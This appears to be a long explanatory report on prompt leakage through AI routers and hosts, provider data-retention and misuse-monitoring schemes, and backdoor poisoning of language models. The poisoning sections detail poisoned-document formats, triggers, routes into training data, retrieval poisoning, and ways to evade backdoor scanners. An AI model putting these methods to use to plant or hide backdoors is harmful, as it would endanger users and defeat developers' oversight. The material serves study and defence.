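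The same person also tested several AWS keys, one of which Dragos had sent through a different router. That router had been passing some of its traffic to the marketplace. Its operator told Dragos that this had stopped, but customers had no way of knowing it had happened. Another seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, which could change the answers and raise the bill for customers who pay by the token.

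When a seller logs prompts on their own machine, the customer has no traces to look for, such as the malware or unfamiliar login that a break-in may leave. A canary may therefore be the only warning. Dragos advises customers to avoid such marketplaces and choose the host themselves.

### MiniMax and the opened links

Dragos's most widely reported finding, and the hardest to interpret, is that between July and October, systems belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory opened the planted links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. These settings clearly gave little protection, but the higher share doesn't show that they made matters worse, since the marked requests may have gone to different models or by different routes.

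Dragos did not name the laboratory in its study, but identified it as MiniMax in a Reuters report relayed by The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026). OpenRouter had already emailed customers to warn that third parties might have read their prompts to MiniMax models, as 송 (2026) reported in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*. In the test behind that warning, someone or something opened the links 40 to 130 hours after Dragos sent them.

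In a notice on 24 November, MiniMax attributed this to its security monitoring. It said an automated system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and opened some of them, including links from zero-retention requests. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties. Three days later, Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026) still described whoever opened the links as unidentified.

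MiniMax's explanation is plausible for most of the evidence. Security systems do open links to look for malicious pages, and one could have been built to do so regardless of privacy settings. The explanation might even account for a link that someone posted in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt containing it. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link. Dragos had told the provider only its first eight characters, and so concluded that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. But the poster could have found the link in a log containing only links, and staff looking into Dragos's complaint would have had a reason to share it.

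The delay of several days fits a security scanner less well, because a scanner that slow can't block an attack, though it might be working through a backlog. It is also harder to see why a scanner would try to copy private code repositories named in the prompts. Software on another company's cloud tried this, and only after requests to that laboratory's models.

Even if MiniMax's account is complete, the company stored part of the content of requests it was not supposed to store. Some private links open a document for anyone who has them, so logging the link can be as bad as logging a password. MiniMax has turned the system off on the forwarding routes it has confirmed and deleted the recorded links from its security logs. These steps limit further harm, but unless MiniMax kept a sealed copy, the deletion also destroyed the best evidence of how many customers were affected.

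A customer's prompts could reach MiniMax's scanner even if the customer had chosen another host. Novita, one such host, confirmed in a public notice that it had forwarded some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service. Dragos also sent prompts to American hosts and saw the scanner react to them. A large US provider kept a link too, and was still visiting the planted address more than two months after a single request to its search service. The search service had good reason to open the link once, but not to keep returning to it.

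These cases need different remedies:

| How the prompt leaked | Evidence | Would deleting prompts after processing have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder copied requests on arrival | The intruder used AWS keys, some of them from rejected requests | No |
| An intruder took stored samples from Together AI | Five of the logins that the intruder tested were canaries | Yes, if Together AI had never stored the samples |
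| A marketplace seller logged prompts | Someone typed the planted passwords by hand | Only if the seller honoured the promise |
| A security system collected links, by MiniMax's account | Automated systems opened the planted links | Only if the promise also covered security logs |

### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter told Dragos on 22 November that it had dropped three hosts and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one host's entry point for one model). Dragos had flagged some of the hosts concerned, and OpenRouter removed other endpoints as a precaution. OpenRouter says it has notified every customer who may be affected and that nobody broke into its own systems. The three dropped hosts are unnamed, and may or may not be the ones Dragos found compromised.

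The protection applies only to customers who choose it, because endpoints without zero-retention status can still serve everyone else. Programmers can restrict each request to zero-retention endpoints, or exclude hosts that may store data. OpenRouter allows such hosts by default. Switching off training in the account settings is weaker, because it excludes hosts that train on prompts but not those that only store them.

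OpenRouter's plans for continuous testing matter more than the removals, because until now a host could earn zero-retention status largely by stating a policy, which Dragos showed guaranteed little. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to run the tests itself, and is checking network routes for hidden forwarding. Hosts that lost the status must provide assurances and pass validation to regain it.

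OpenRouter also lists the hosts' public statements, including those of Together AI, Novita and Phala. Phala's enclave-protected service had a server running in developer bypass mode. Some affected hosts have published nothing. Customers can still act without knowing exactly what leaked. Atlas Cloud told users of three MiniMax models it resells to treat every secret they had sent as exposed, check their prompts and outputs for keys and private links, and cancel any they found. This is sound advice because keys are easy to replace, but a hospital can't replace a patient's diagnosis once it has leaked.

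### What the canaries can show

When someone uses a canary, it is very strong evidence that a person or program read the prompt. When nobody does, it is much weaker evidence of safety, because the thief has to copy the request, notice the bait and decide to use it. Suppose an intruder copies a share $c$ of all requests and tries a share $f$ of the secrets in them. If these choices are random, the chance that $n$ canaries produce no alarm is

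$$(1 - cf)^n.$$

An intruder who copies 1% of requests and tries 5% of the secrets in them has about a 61% chance of trying none of 1,000 canaries. With 10,000 canaries, that chance falls below 1%. But no number of canaries helps if the intruder tries none of the secrets ($f = 0$), for example because they want medical letters, not cloud accounts. A careful intruder might also recognise the canaries, or wait until after the study ended to try them.

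A hospital running its own test should therefore plant something a thief of medical data would use, such as an invented patient with a unique phone number or a link to a private results page. The hospital would have to keep the invented patient out of its real records.

The three compromised hosts are a minimum count. They can't be used to estimate what share of the industry is compromised, because Dragos chose which services to test and how many prompts to send to each. The finding of complete theft in October covers only a few short windows, and if the researchers found those windows by looking for runs of stolen keys, they would expect a rate near 100%. The result is still striking, because an intruder who copied a random nine in ten requests would have almost no chance of catching 200 in a row.

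MiniMax's figure needs the most care because Dragos measured how often something opened a link, and every test prompt contained one. If MiniMax's account is right, its system would have ignored an ordinary prompt with no link. "More than half of prompts" would then be fair for the test prompts but a poor estimate for ordinary text such as a hospital's letters. However, a company that stored whole prompts and never opened the links would have passed Dragos's test.

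### Monitoring for misuse without keeping prompts

Dragos's results support storing less. The intruder at Together AI could steal prompts because the company had stored them, and *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports another leak of customers' conversations that November. But storing the samples also let Together AI read through them to see what was lost and whom to warn. A host that stores no prompts can't do this after an intruder copies its traffic. It can still record who sent each request, when, and where it went, which is enough to tell customers they may be affected so they can check their own copies.

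Catching customers who misuse a model is harder when the provider doesn't keep the text of their requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's zero-retention safety checks examine each request separately, while some harmful plans become visible only across many. For example, an attacker may reword a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through, but each attempt looks like a single odd question when checked separately.

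Anthropic responded in June 2026 by requiring businesses that used its model Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, even if their contracts promised zero retention. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years, and approved reviewers could read it through a logged process. Many businesses refused to use the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test with secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the questions. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular and that it might lose business if rivals didn't adopt a similar one.

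Anthropic then announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the 30-day retention period but moves the data to the customer's own servers or a cloud provider such as Google or Amazon. Customers can hold the encryption keys. Anthropic planned to introduce it in the autumn, and meanwhile let eligible businesses use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention.

OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. It works roughly as follows:

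1. The prompts and answers stay on the customer's servers. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.
2. Automated software searches related requests for patterns of misuse.
3. If the software finds one, OpenAI receives only a label for the type of activity and its severity. The customer receives the full alert.
4. The customer investigates, and can choose to show OpenAI the text in order to appeal.

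OpenAI makes one exception to zero retention. It keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them and staff have to review them first.

Both designs would remove a large store of readable prompts from the provider, which is an improvement on Anthropic's June rule, but the provider's software could still read the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that a program has to decrypt prompts to scan them, wherever they are, so "our employees can't see it" is a weaker promise than "our systems can't see it". An intruder who took over the scanning software might be able to read everything it decrypts. When the two plans appeared, neither company had published an independent audit or the criteria for flagging a customer.

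Leaving the records with the customer also makes misuse harder to detect, because a customer who is misusing the model has a motive to alter or delete them. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how the software would notice this. Detecting attackers who coordinate across accounts, which the announcement mentions, could require comparing records on several customers' servers without seeing their contents.

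A hospital that accepts either arrangement must guard a month or more of prompts, which may include thousands of patients' letters. Its investigators can search these records after a breach, but an intruder could search them too. Courts may also seek them. In the *New York Times* copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect zero-retention customers because it had never stored their data. Neither company has said whether a court could demand logs from a customer's servers in a case against the AI company.

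## How few documents poison a model: the 250-document experiment

Unlike the prompt thieves of 2026, who read what customers sent, an attacker who poisons training data changes how the model behaves for its users. The attacker may not need to break into anything, because developers collect most of their training text from the open web. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and several universities reported that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. That backdoor only made the models write gibberish, and in a 2026 test of a more dangerous one, 250 documents had no effect.

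### A share of the data or a number of documents

Researchers used to measure a poisoning attack by the share of the training data the attacker controlled. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1%. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights and tried four attacks. Three used a trigger to make the model write gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions or stop refusing harmful requests. The fourth needed no trigger and made the model favour certain products or false facts for every user. All but the attack on refusals still had a measurable effect after further training turned the models into chatbots. The gibberish attack persisted even when the attacker controlled only 0.001% of the data.

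If poisoning a model requires controlling a certain share of its training data, large models are fairly safe, because they train on more text. A common rule is 20 tokens per weight, so a model with 13 billion weights needs 260 billion tokens. Controlling 0.1% of that means writing 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the 2025 experiment. But Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so a given share was always the same number of documents, and their results couldn't show which of the two mattered.

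### What the experiment did

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using 20 tokens per weight. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. Three runs of each combination gave 72 models, each trained on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens.

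Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned from these documents would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce nonsense. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that switches off refusals couldn't be measured until the model had learned to refuse.

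To measure success, they gave each model 300 excerpts, with and without the trigger, and let it continue them. They then computed the perplexity of the continuations, which for $n$ tokens is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of each token given the text before it. If every token had a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. Random text consists of very unlikely tokens, so its perplexity is much higher. The researchers counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, since the text had visibly fallen apart by then.

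The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the poisoned share was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%.$$

| Poisoned documents | Share of the largest model's training tokens | Result at all four sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00006% | No reliable backdoor |
| 250 | 0.00016% | Perplexity rose by more than 200 |
| 500 | 0.0003% | Perplexity rose by roughly 350 to 460 |

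The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens, about 22 times their share of the largest model's. Yet the smallest model was the least affected, when it should have been the most affected if that share had determined the outcome. Anthropic's summary of the results shows its perplexity rising by about 240 by the end of training, compared with roughly 400 to 520 for the three larger models. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

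In the two largest models, the backdoor began to form after training on 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the full dataset contained 250 or 500 of them. This fits the failure of the runs with only 100 poisoned documents, which ended at about the point where the backdoor would have begun to form.

### Why more clean text doesn't dilute the poison

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which could make up for the extra clean text they are trained on. That is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because poisoning a model of the same size still took about the same number of documents when it was trained on four times as much clean text.

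A simpler explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger. The model needs enough examples to learn what follows that string, and another billion ordinary pages offer no examples to the contrary. Nobody has isolated this effect, but it would explain why poison that lowers a model's general quality behaves differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share $q$ of the training tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

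$$\Delta \approx C q^a,$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Here the share does matter, presumably because the corrupted text pulls on the same predictions that the clean text is improving.

Souly and colleagues tried a second backdoor to check that the result wasn't specific to gibberish. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a checkpoint halfway through its training, and taught it to switch from English to German after three Latin words. They varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step). The total number of poisoned examples again predicted success much better than their share of the data. Starting from an earlier or later checkpoint made little difference when they held the learning rate constant.

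Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each of them less effective. The researchers suspect that the model needs several successive updates to learn the behaviour, and a crowded batch uses many examples in a single update. An attacker whose pages are scattered through a huge web crawl wouldn't have this problem.

### Fine-tuning, and what clean training does afterwards

The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where a more harmful backdoor was possible. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with the trigger. Increasing the fine-tuning set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The model still refused when the trigger was absent, so it would have passed an ordinary safety test.

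They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German. At all three dataset sizes they tried, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%. For $k$ poisoned examples in a set of $n$, the results roughly fitted

$$\text{success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^k}.$$

According to this formula, a set of 100,000 examples takes only about a sixth more poison to reach 80% than a set of 1,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas might fit the same points, so extending this one to much larger sets is unsafe. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, mattered more than the amount of clean data. Lowering the rate from the highest setting they tried to the lowest raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

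These are small numbers for an organisation that pays people to write its examples. If a hospital commissioned 10,000 sample answers, one dishonest contractor could easily supply 90 of them.

Clean training after the poison weakened the backdoor to varying degrees. In Pythia, the switch to German faded slowly over at least 1,700 further steps. Right after poisoning, Pythia also sometimes switched language at phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training soon stopped this while the real trigger still worked, which helps the attacker by leaving fewer accidental signs of the backdoor. In Llama, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples after the poison brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

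Training aimed at the bad behaviour worked much faster. After 100 or more examples of German questions with English answers, the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded less than 30% of the time, and similar training nearly eliminated it in Pythia. But the researchers knew which behaviour to correct. Developers train chatbots not to help with crimes anyway, but they have no reason to train against an unknown string that produces gibberish.

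The Alan Turing Institute's *Replication Guide* covers that second situation. It repeats the 250-document attack on a very small version of the open model OLMo 3, with 190 million weights, then fine-tunes the model on ordinary assistant data. The fine-tuning weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it. The trigger raised perplexity by 916 before fine-tuning, by 913 after 10,000 clean examples, by 540 after 58,000, and by 301 after 150,000, which is still six times the threshold for a successful attack.

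### From gibberish to dangerous commands

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the 250-document result doesn't prove that so little poison could teach a leading model a complicated rule for stealing data. The caution is fair, because gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to plant and 13 billion weights is small by 2026 standards. Even Covenant-72B, which strangers trained together over the internet, is more than five times larger.

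*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest so far to testing a dangerous backdoor. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, then used three rounds of training on clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The poison was meant to make the agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could replace that program at any time, so the backdoor could be put to new uses long after training.

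One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing "anthropic". Such a path could occur naturally on a targeted company's computers, so the attacker wouldn't need to reach the agent. This trigger also worked with paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data.

The wording of the poisoned documents strongly affected the attack's success. Some documents imitated chats in which an assistant gave the malicious command. Others, written as change logs, manuals or forum answers, stated that the trigger called for the command. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the file-path attack on the largest model worked on 92.7% of requests with the plain statements and 3.2% with the imitation chats. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a habit of replying in a certain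 way, but not what the model has learned as fact. The more effective poison is also harder to filter out, since a false sentence in a manual is harder to spot than a fake chat.

The 92.7% is the share of requests for which the agent gave the command at least once in 32 tries. On a single try, the rate was 50.9%. The next table gives the 32-try rates after all the clean training, for poison written as plain statements.

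| Model | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Training tokens | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | File path | About 500,000 | 100 billion | 92.7% |
| 4 billion | File path | 250 | 100 billion | 0% |
| 1.7 billion | File path | 2,500 | 40 billion | 0% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | About 500,000 | 100 billion | 10.5% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 100 billion | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 2,500 | 100 billion | 1.4% |
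| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 40 billion | 20.8% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 15 billion | 0.6% |

Hu and colleagues got no successes with 250 documents, at any model size or with either trigger. Their result isn't quite comparable with the gibberish experiment because their documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each. A closer match for Souly and colleagues' 420,000 tokens is 2,500 of these documents, or 500,000 tokens. At that dose, the file-path trigger never worked and the rare-string trigger worked 1.4% of the time. The backdoor does survive at this low dose, as Hu and colleagues stress, but the evidence is one training run and a trigger that rarely worked.

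It is also unclear whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data for this kind of backdoor. The same 50,000 documents gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% at the three model sizes, which fits neither rule. Each rate came from a single run, and runs that differed only in their random starting point could vary widely. At the 0.1% dose, the file-path attack's success rate on the 1.7-billion-weight model ranged from 24% to 84% across three runs.

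The larger models were consistently more vulnerable at that dose, and Hu and colleagues expect the trend to continue. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite for a different attack. They planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. In the largest model, poisoning 0.1% of the data raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. The smallest kept about 40% of the shift. This may be partly because a general preference can show up in any answer, so fine-tuning can change it, while clean data rarely affects behaviour that depends on a trigger. The evidence doesn't yet support a general rule that bigger models are easier to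 poison.

Two other attacks show that a defender can't rely only on searching the data for a trigger beside a bad answer, or assume that more poison always does more harm. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used optimised text to teach a model a secret answer to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data. They poisoned less than 0.005% of the tokens. They propose the technique as a way for a dataset's owner to prove that somebody trained on the data, but an attacker could use it too.

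*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) used poison to make GPT-2 Small leak a victim's social security number from its training set. Without poison, the model gave the correct number a probability of 0.002. With 50 crafted examples, this rose to 0.09. The attack worked best with 100 examples and was weaker with 500 or 1,000, because the extra poison overshot the effect the attack relies on. Poisoning can therefore also cause the kind of leak that differential privacy is meant to prevent.

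### Why differential privacy gives no useful limit

Differential privacy also protects against a single poisoned record, but the guarantee weakens for a group of poisoned records, just as it does for a person whose details appear in many training sequences.

To see why, start with a clean dataset $D_0$ and add poisoned records one at a time, giving $D_1$, $D_2$ and so on up to $D_k$. Each step can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\epsilon}$, plus the allowance $\delta$. After $k$ steps the limits have multiplied together:

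$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D_k) \in O] \le e^{k\epsilon}\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D_0) \in O] + \delta\,\frac{e^{k\epsilon}-1}{e^{\epsilon}-1}.$$

Let $O$ be the set of all models that contain the backdoor. With VaultGemma's budget of $\epsilon = 2$ and 250 poisoned records, the first factor is

$$e^{250 \times 2} = e^{500} \approx 10^{217}.$$

A probability can't exceed 1, so a limit this large rules nothing out. The guarantee stops being useful long before 250. If clean training had a one-in-a-million chance of producing the backdoor by accident, seven poisoned records would push the limit above 100%. With VaultGemma's $\delta$, the second term alone passes 100% at thirteen records, however unlikely the backdoor was under clean training. A poisoned document of average length would also span two or three of VaultGemma's training sequences, each counted as a separate record.

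A developer would need $\epsilon = 2/250 = 0.008$ to limit the combined influence of 250 records as tightly as VaultGemma limits the influence of one. The smallest $\epsilon$ among Google's keyboard models is 0.994 for each phone, which is more than 100 times looser, and those models are tiny.

Clipping and noise may well still stop VaultGemma from learning a rare trigger from 250 documents, just as they stopped GPT-2 from learning invented facts that appeared 60 times in every pass. Souly and colleagues didn't test this, because they trained their models without differential privacy. A developer who wants to rely on this protection would have to test it against actual attacks, because the formula doesn't guarantee that it will work.

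### Getting the documents into the data

Souly and colleagues mixed the poison into the training data themselves. A real attacker has to get it past whoever builds the dataset, and Anthropic argues that this was always the harder part. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could add more poison by making the page longer.

Graf and colleagues estimated the difficulty for one route, comments under web pages. They checked about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, and found comments on 3.4%. They then replaced existing comments with poisoned ones in their own copy of the data, without posting anything online, and ran the pages through the software used to prepare the open dataset Dolma 3. The text extractor kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a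 random page ends up in the training data is therefore

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents, which Graf and colleagues consider practical with automated software. Most of those attempts would fail only because the page has no comments. An attacker who skipped such pages would need to post around 6,300 comments, if the sites published them all and moderators left them up.

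These figures probably make the attack look easier than it is. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain fewer than 10,000 words, compared with 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' poison. Nobody has shown that 250 comments would have the same effect. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed the gibberish attack, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived. Advertisements were useless to an attacker because the crawler saves the page before the advert loads.

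An attacker can get into some datasets more cheaply, for example by buying domains on a dataset's list of web addresses. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that about $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million captioned images, or about 40,000 items. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia just before it publishes one of its regular snapshots, which will keep the edit even if volunteers soon reverse it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text could be altered this way, which is about 0.27% of the training dataset Dolma. The researchers behind these estimates showed that the routes were open but didn't use them to poison anyone's model.

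The best-known real campaign is probably the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites that publish millions of articles but attract few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its test answers. A later academic audit in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found a rate of around 5%, and attributed the repetition to a shortage of reliable articles on those topics. Both audits tested chatbots that could search the web, and some answers cited the network's pages, which shows that planted articles can reach users through search. No one has proven the more worrying claim, that the network has changed what models learn in training.

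### Poisoning what the model looks up

An attacker needs far fewer malicious documents to poison the material a model looks up than to poison its training data. Many applications search a database for passages relevant to the user's question and add them to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The attacker plants a document that the search will find for a particular question and that contains the answer they want the model to give. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* describes an attack called PoisonedRAG that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents for each targeted question.

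For the hospital, this is a more immediate danger than a poisoned web crawl. Suppose its assistant looks up treatment guidelines in a shared folder. Five false documents about the dose of one drug could change the assistant's answer about that dose as soon as the search system indexes them, while its other answers stay correct. Staff who test the assistant on other drugs would notice nothing. But the false documents are ordinary files, so once someone finds them, the hospital can delete them without retraining the model.

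## Finding and removing a poison after training

Poison in a model's weights is much harder to remove than a false file in a folder the model searches. Someone who suspects a backdoor has to find out whether it exists, which training data caused it and how to remove it. Scanners now find simple backdoors in small and medium-sized models fairly reliably, but they can't show that a model has none. The only dependable way to remove a backdoor is to go back to a checkpoint from before the model was trained on the poison and retrain on data without it.

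Ordinary testing won't find an unknown trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 125 trillion three-token phrases, and testing them all at 1,000 per second would take about 4,000 years.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A backdoored model may leak its trigger for the same reason that other models leak phone numbers, which is that it has memorised training examples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that uses this. It needs the model's weights but no information about the trigger:

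1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model often responds by writing out something close to a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in the outputs, much as biologists look for repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores the effect of each piece.
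4. It tries the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them sharply changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its answer differs from the usual one, and the answer becomes more predictable. The scanner measures predictability by entropy, which for next-token probabilities $p_i$ is

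$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

The entropy is about 2.08 if eight tokens are equally likely and zero if the model is certain of the next token. A trigger that always produces the same sentence pushes the entropy close to zero.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor of that kind, with sizes from 270 million to 14 billion weights. It caught 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With a sample that small, a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. The scanner also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. For that test, though, the researchers measured security flaws in the code, and a responder may not know what kind of harm to measure.

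The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that quite different words can work too. An attacker could make scanning harder by training the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) searches for the attacker's chosen answer instead of the trigger. Its scanner tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of that answer, adding it to the end of a set of harmless prompts and letting the model continue. A clean model continues differently for each prompt, while a backdoored model given the right first token tends to complete the attacker's answer every time. The scanner needs only the model's output probabilities, so it could work without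 the weights. Across 153 models it reached an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. But when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on three families of their own models, it caught between 43% and 92% of the backdoors.

Both scanners work best when the trigger always leads to the same answer. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges this and recommends the company's scanner as only one of several defences. A trigger also need not be a phrase. *Lethe* (2025) describes triggers that consist of a writing style, or of several words that must all appear in different parts of the prompt. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), even fine-tuning the model can be the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers that depend on meaning, such as the prompt implying that the year is 2028. Their methods worked only on toy examples,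 even though they already knew what the backdoor did.

### Inspecting the model's activations

As a network processes a prompt, each layer computes numbers called activations. A simple classifier, called a probe, can learn to recognise patterns in them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99, without having been trained on the trigger. Such a probe could block a bad answer while the model is in use, but it can't find the backdoor in advance, because the pattern appears only once somebody enters the trigger.

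Probes can also measure the wrong property. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model that switches from English to French after nine Latin tokens. Language probes classified the text as English through the middle and later layers, even though the model was about to write French. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers split activations into separate features and found some that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. The researchers already had triggered prompts to compare with ordinary ones, but a responder usually doesn't have any.

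Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, avoid this problem by training a second model to imitate the suspect. They start with a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then run both models on a larger set of prompts and add up the differences over the layers:

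$$s(x) = \sum_l \lVert h_l^{\text{imitation}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \rVert.$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the list of activations at layer $l$ for the prompt $x$. A high score suggests the suspect model is doing something the imitation never learned.

Prompts on subjects close to the trigger also score higher than normal. One test backdoor made the model quote Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. On a version of the score that compares only the directions of the activations, the real triggers were 204 standard deviations above normal and prompts close to them were 3.7 above, which could be enough to point an investigator to the subject. In all eight backdoored models, triggered prompts stood out by at least 4.8 standard deviations. But Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately put some prompts close to the triggers in their test set. A responder might have none, especially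 if the trigger is a random string with no subject.

### Comparing the weights with an earlier copy

A responder who has the model from before a suspicious round of fine-tuning can subtract the old weights from the new ones. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly this difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to amplify the same tokens. Khilar therefore also scores several clean fine-tuned versions, and computes how far each token's score $s$ is from their average $\mu$ in standard deviations $\sigma$:

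$$z = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. In two small models of about 360 million weights, it ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, and a version for detection flagged none of six clean models. The method doesn't require running the suspect model. It would suit the hospital, which could keep the base model and make clean fine-tuned versions for comparison, though it wouldn't reveal a backdoor already in the base model.

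An attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. When Khilar added a penalty for high scores during the poisoning, the method failed on all eight models while the backdoor still worked every time. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) covers a US intelligence research programme that began testing backdoor detectors in 2020. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis works much less well on large models, and that trigger reconstruction was more successful, though slower.

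| Method | What the responder needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed answers | Weights | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Microsoft's scanner, insecure code | Weights and a test for insecure code | 5 of 6 | not given |
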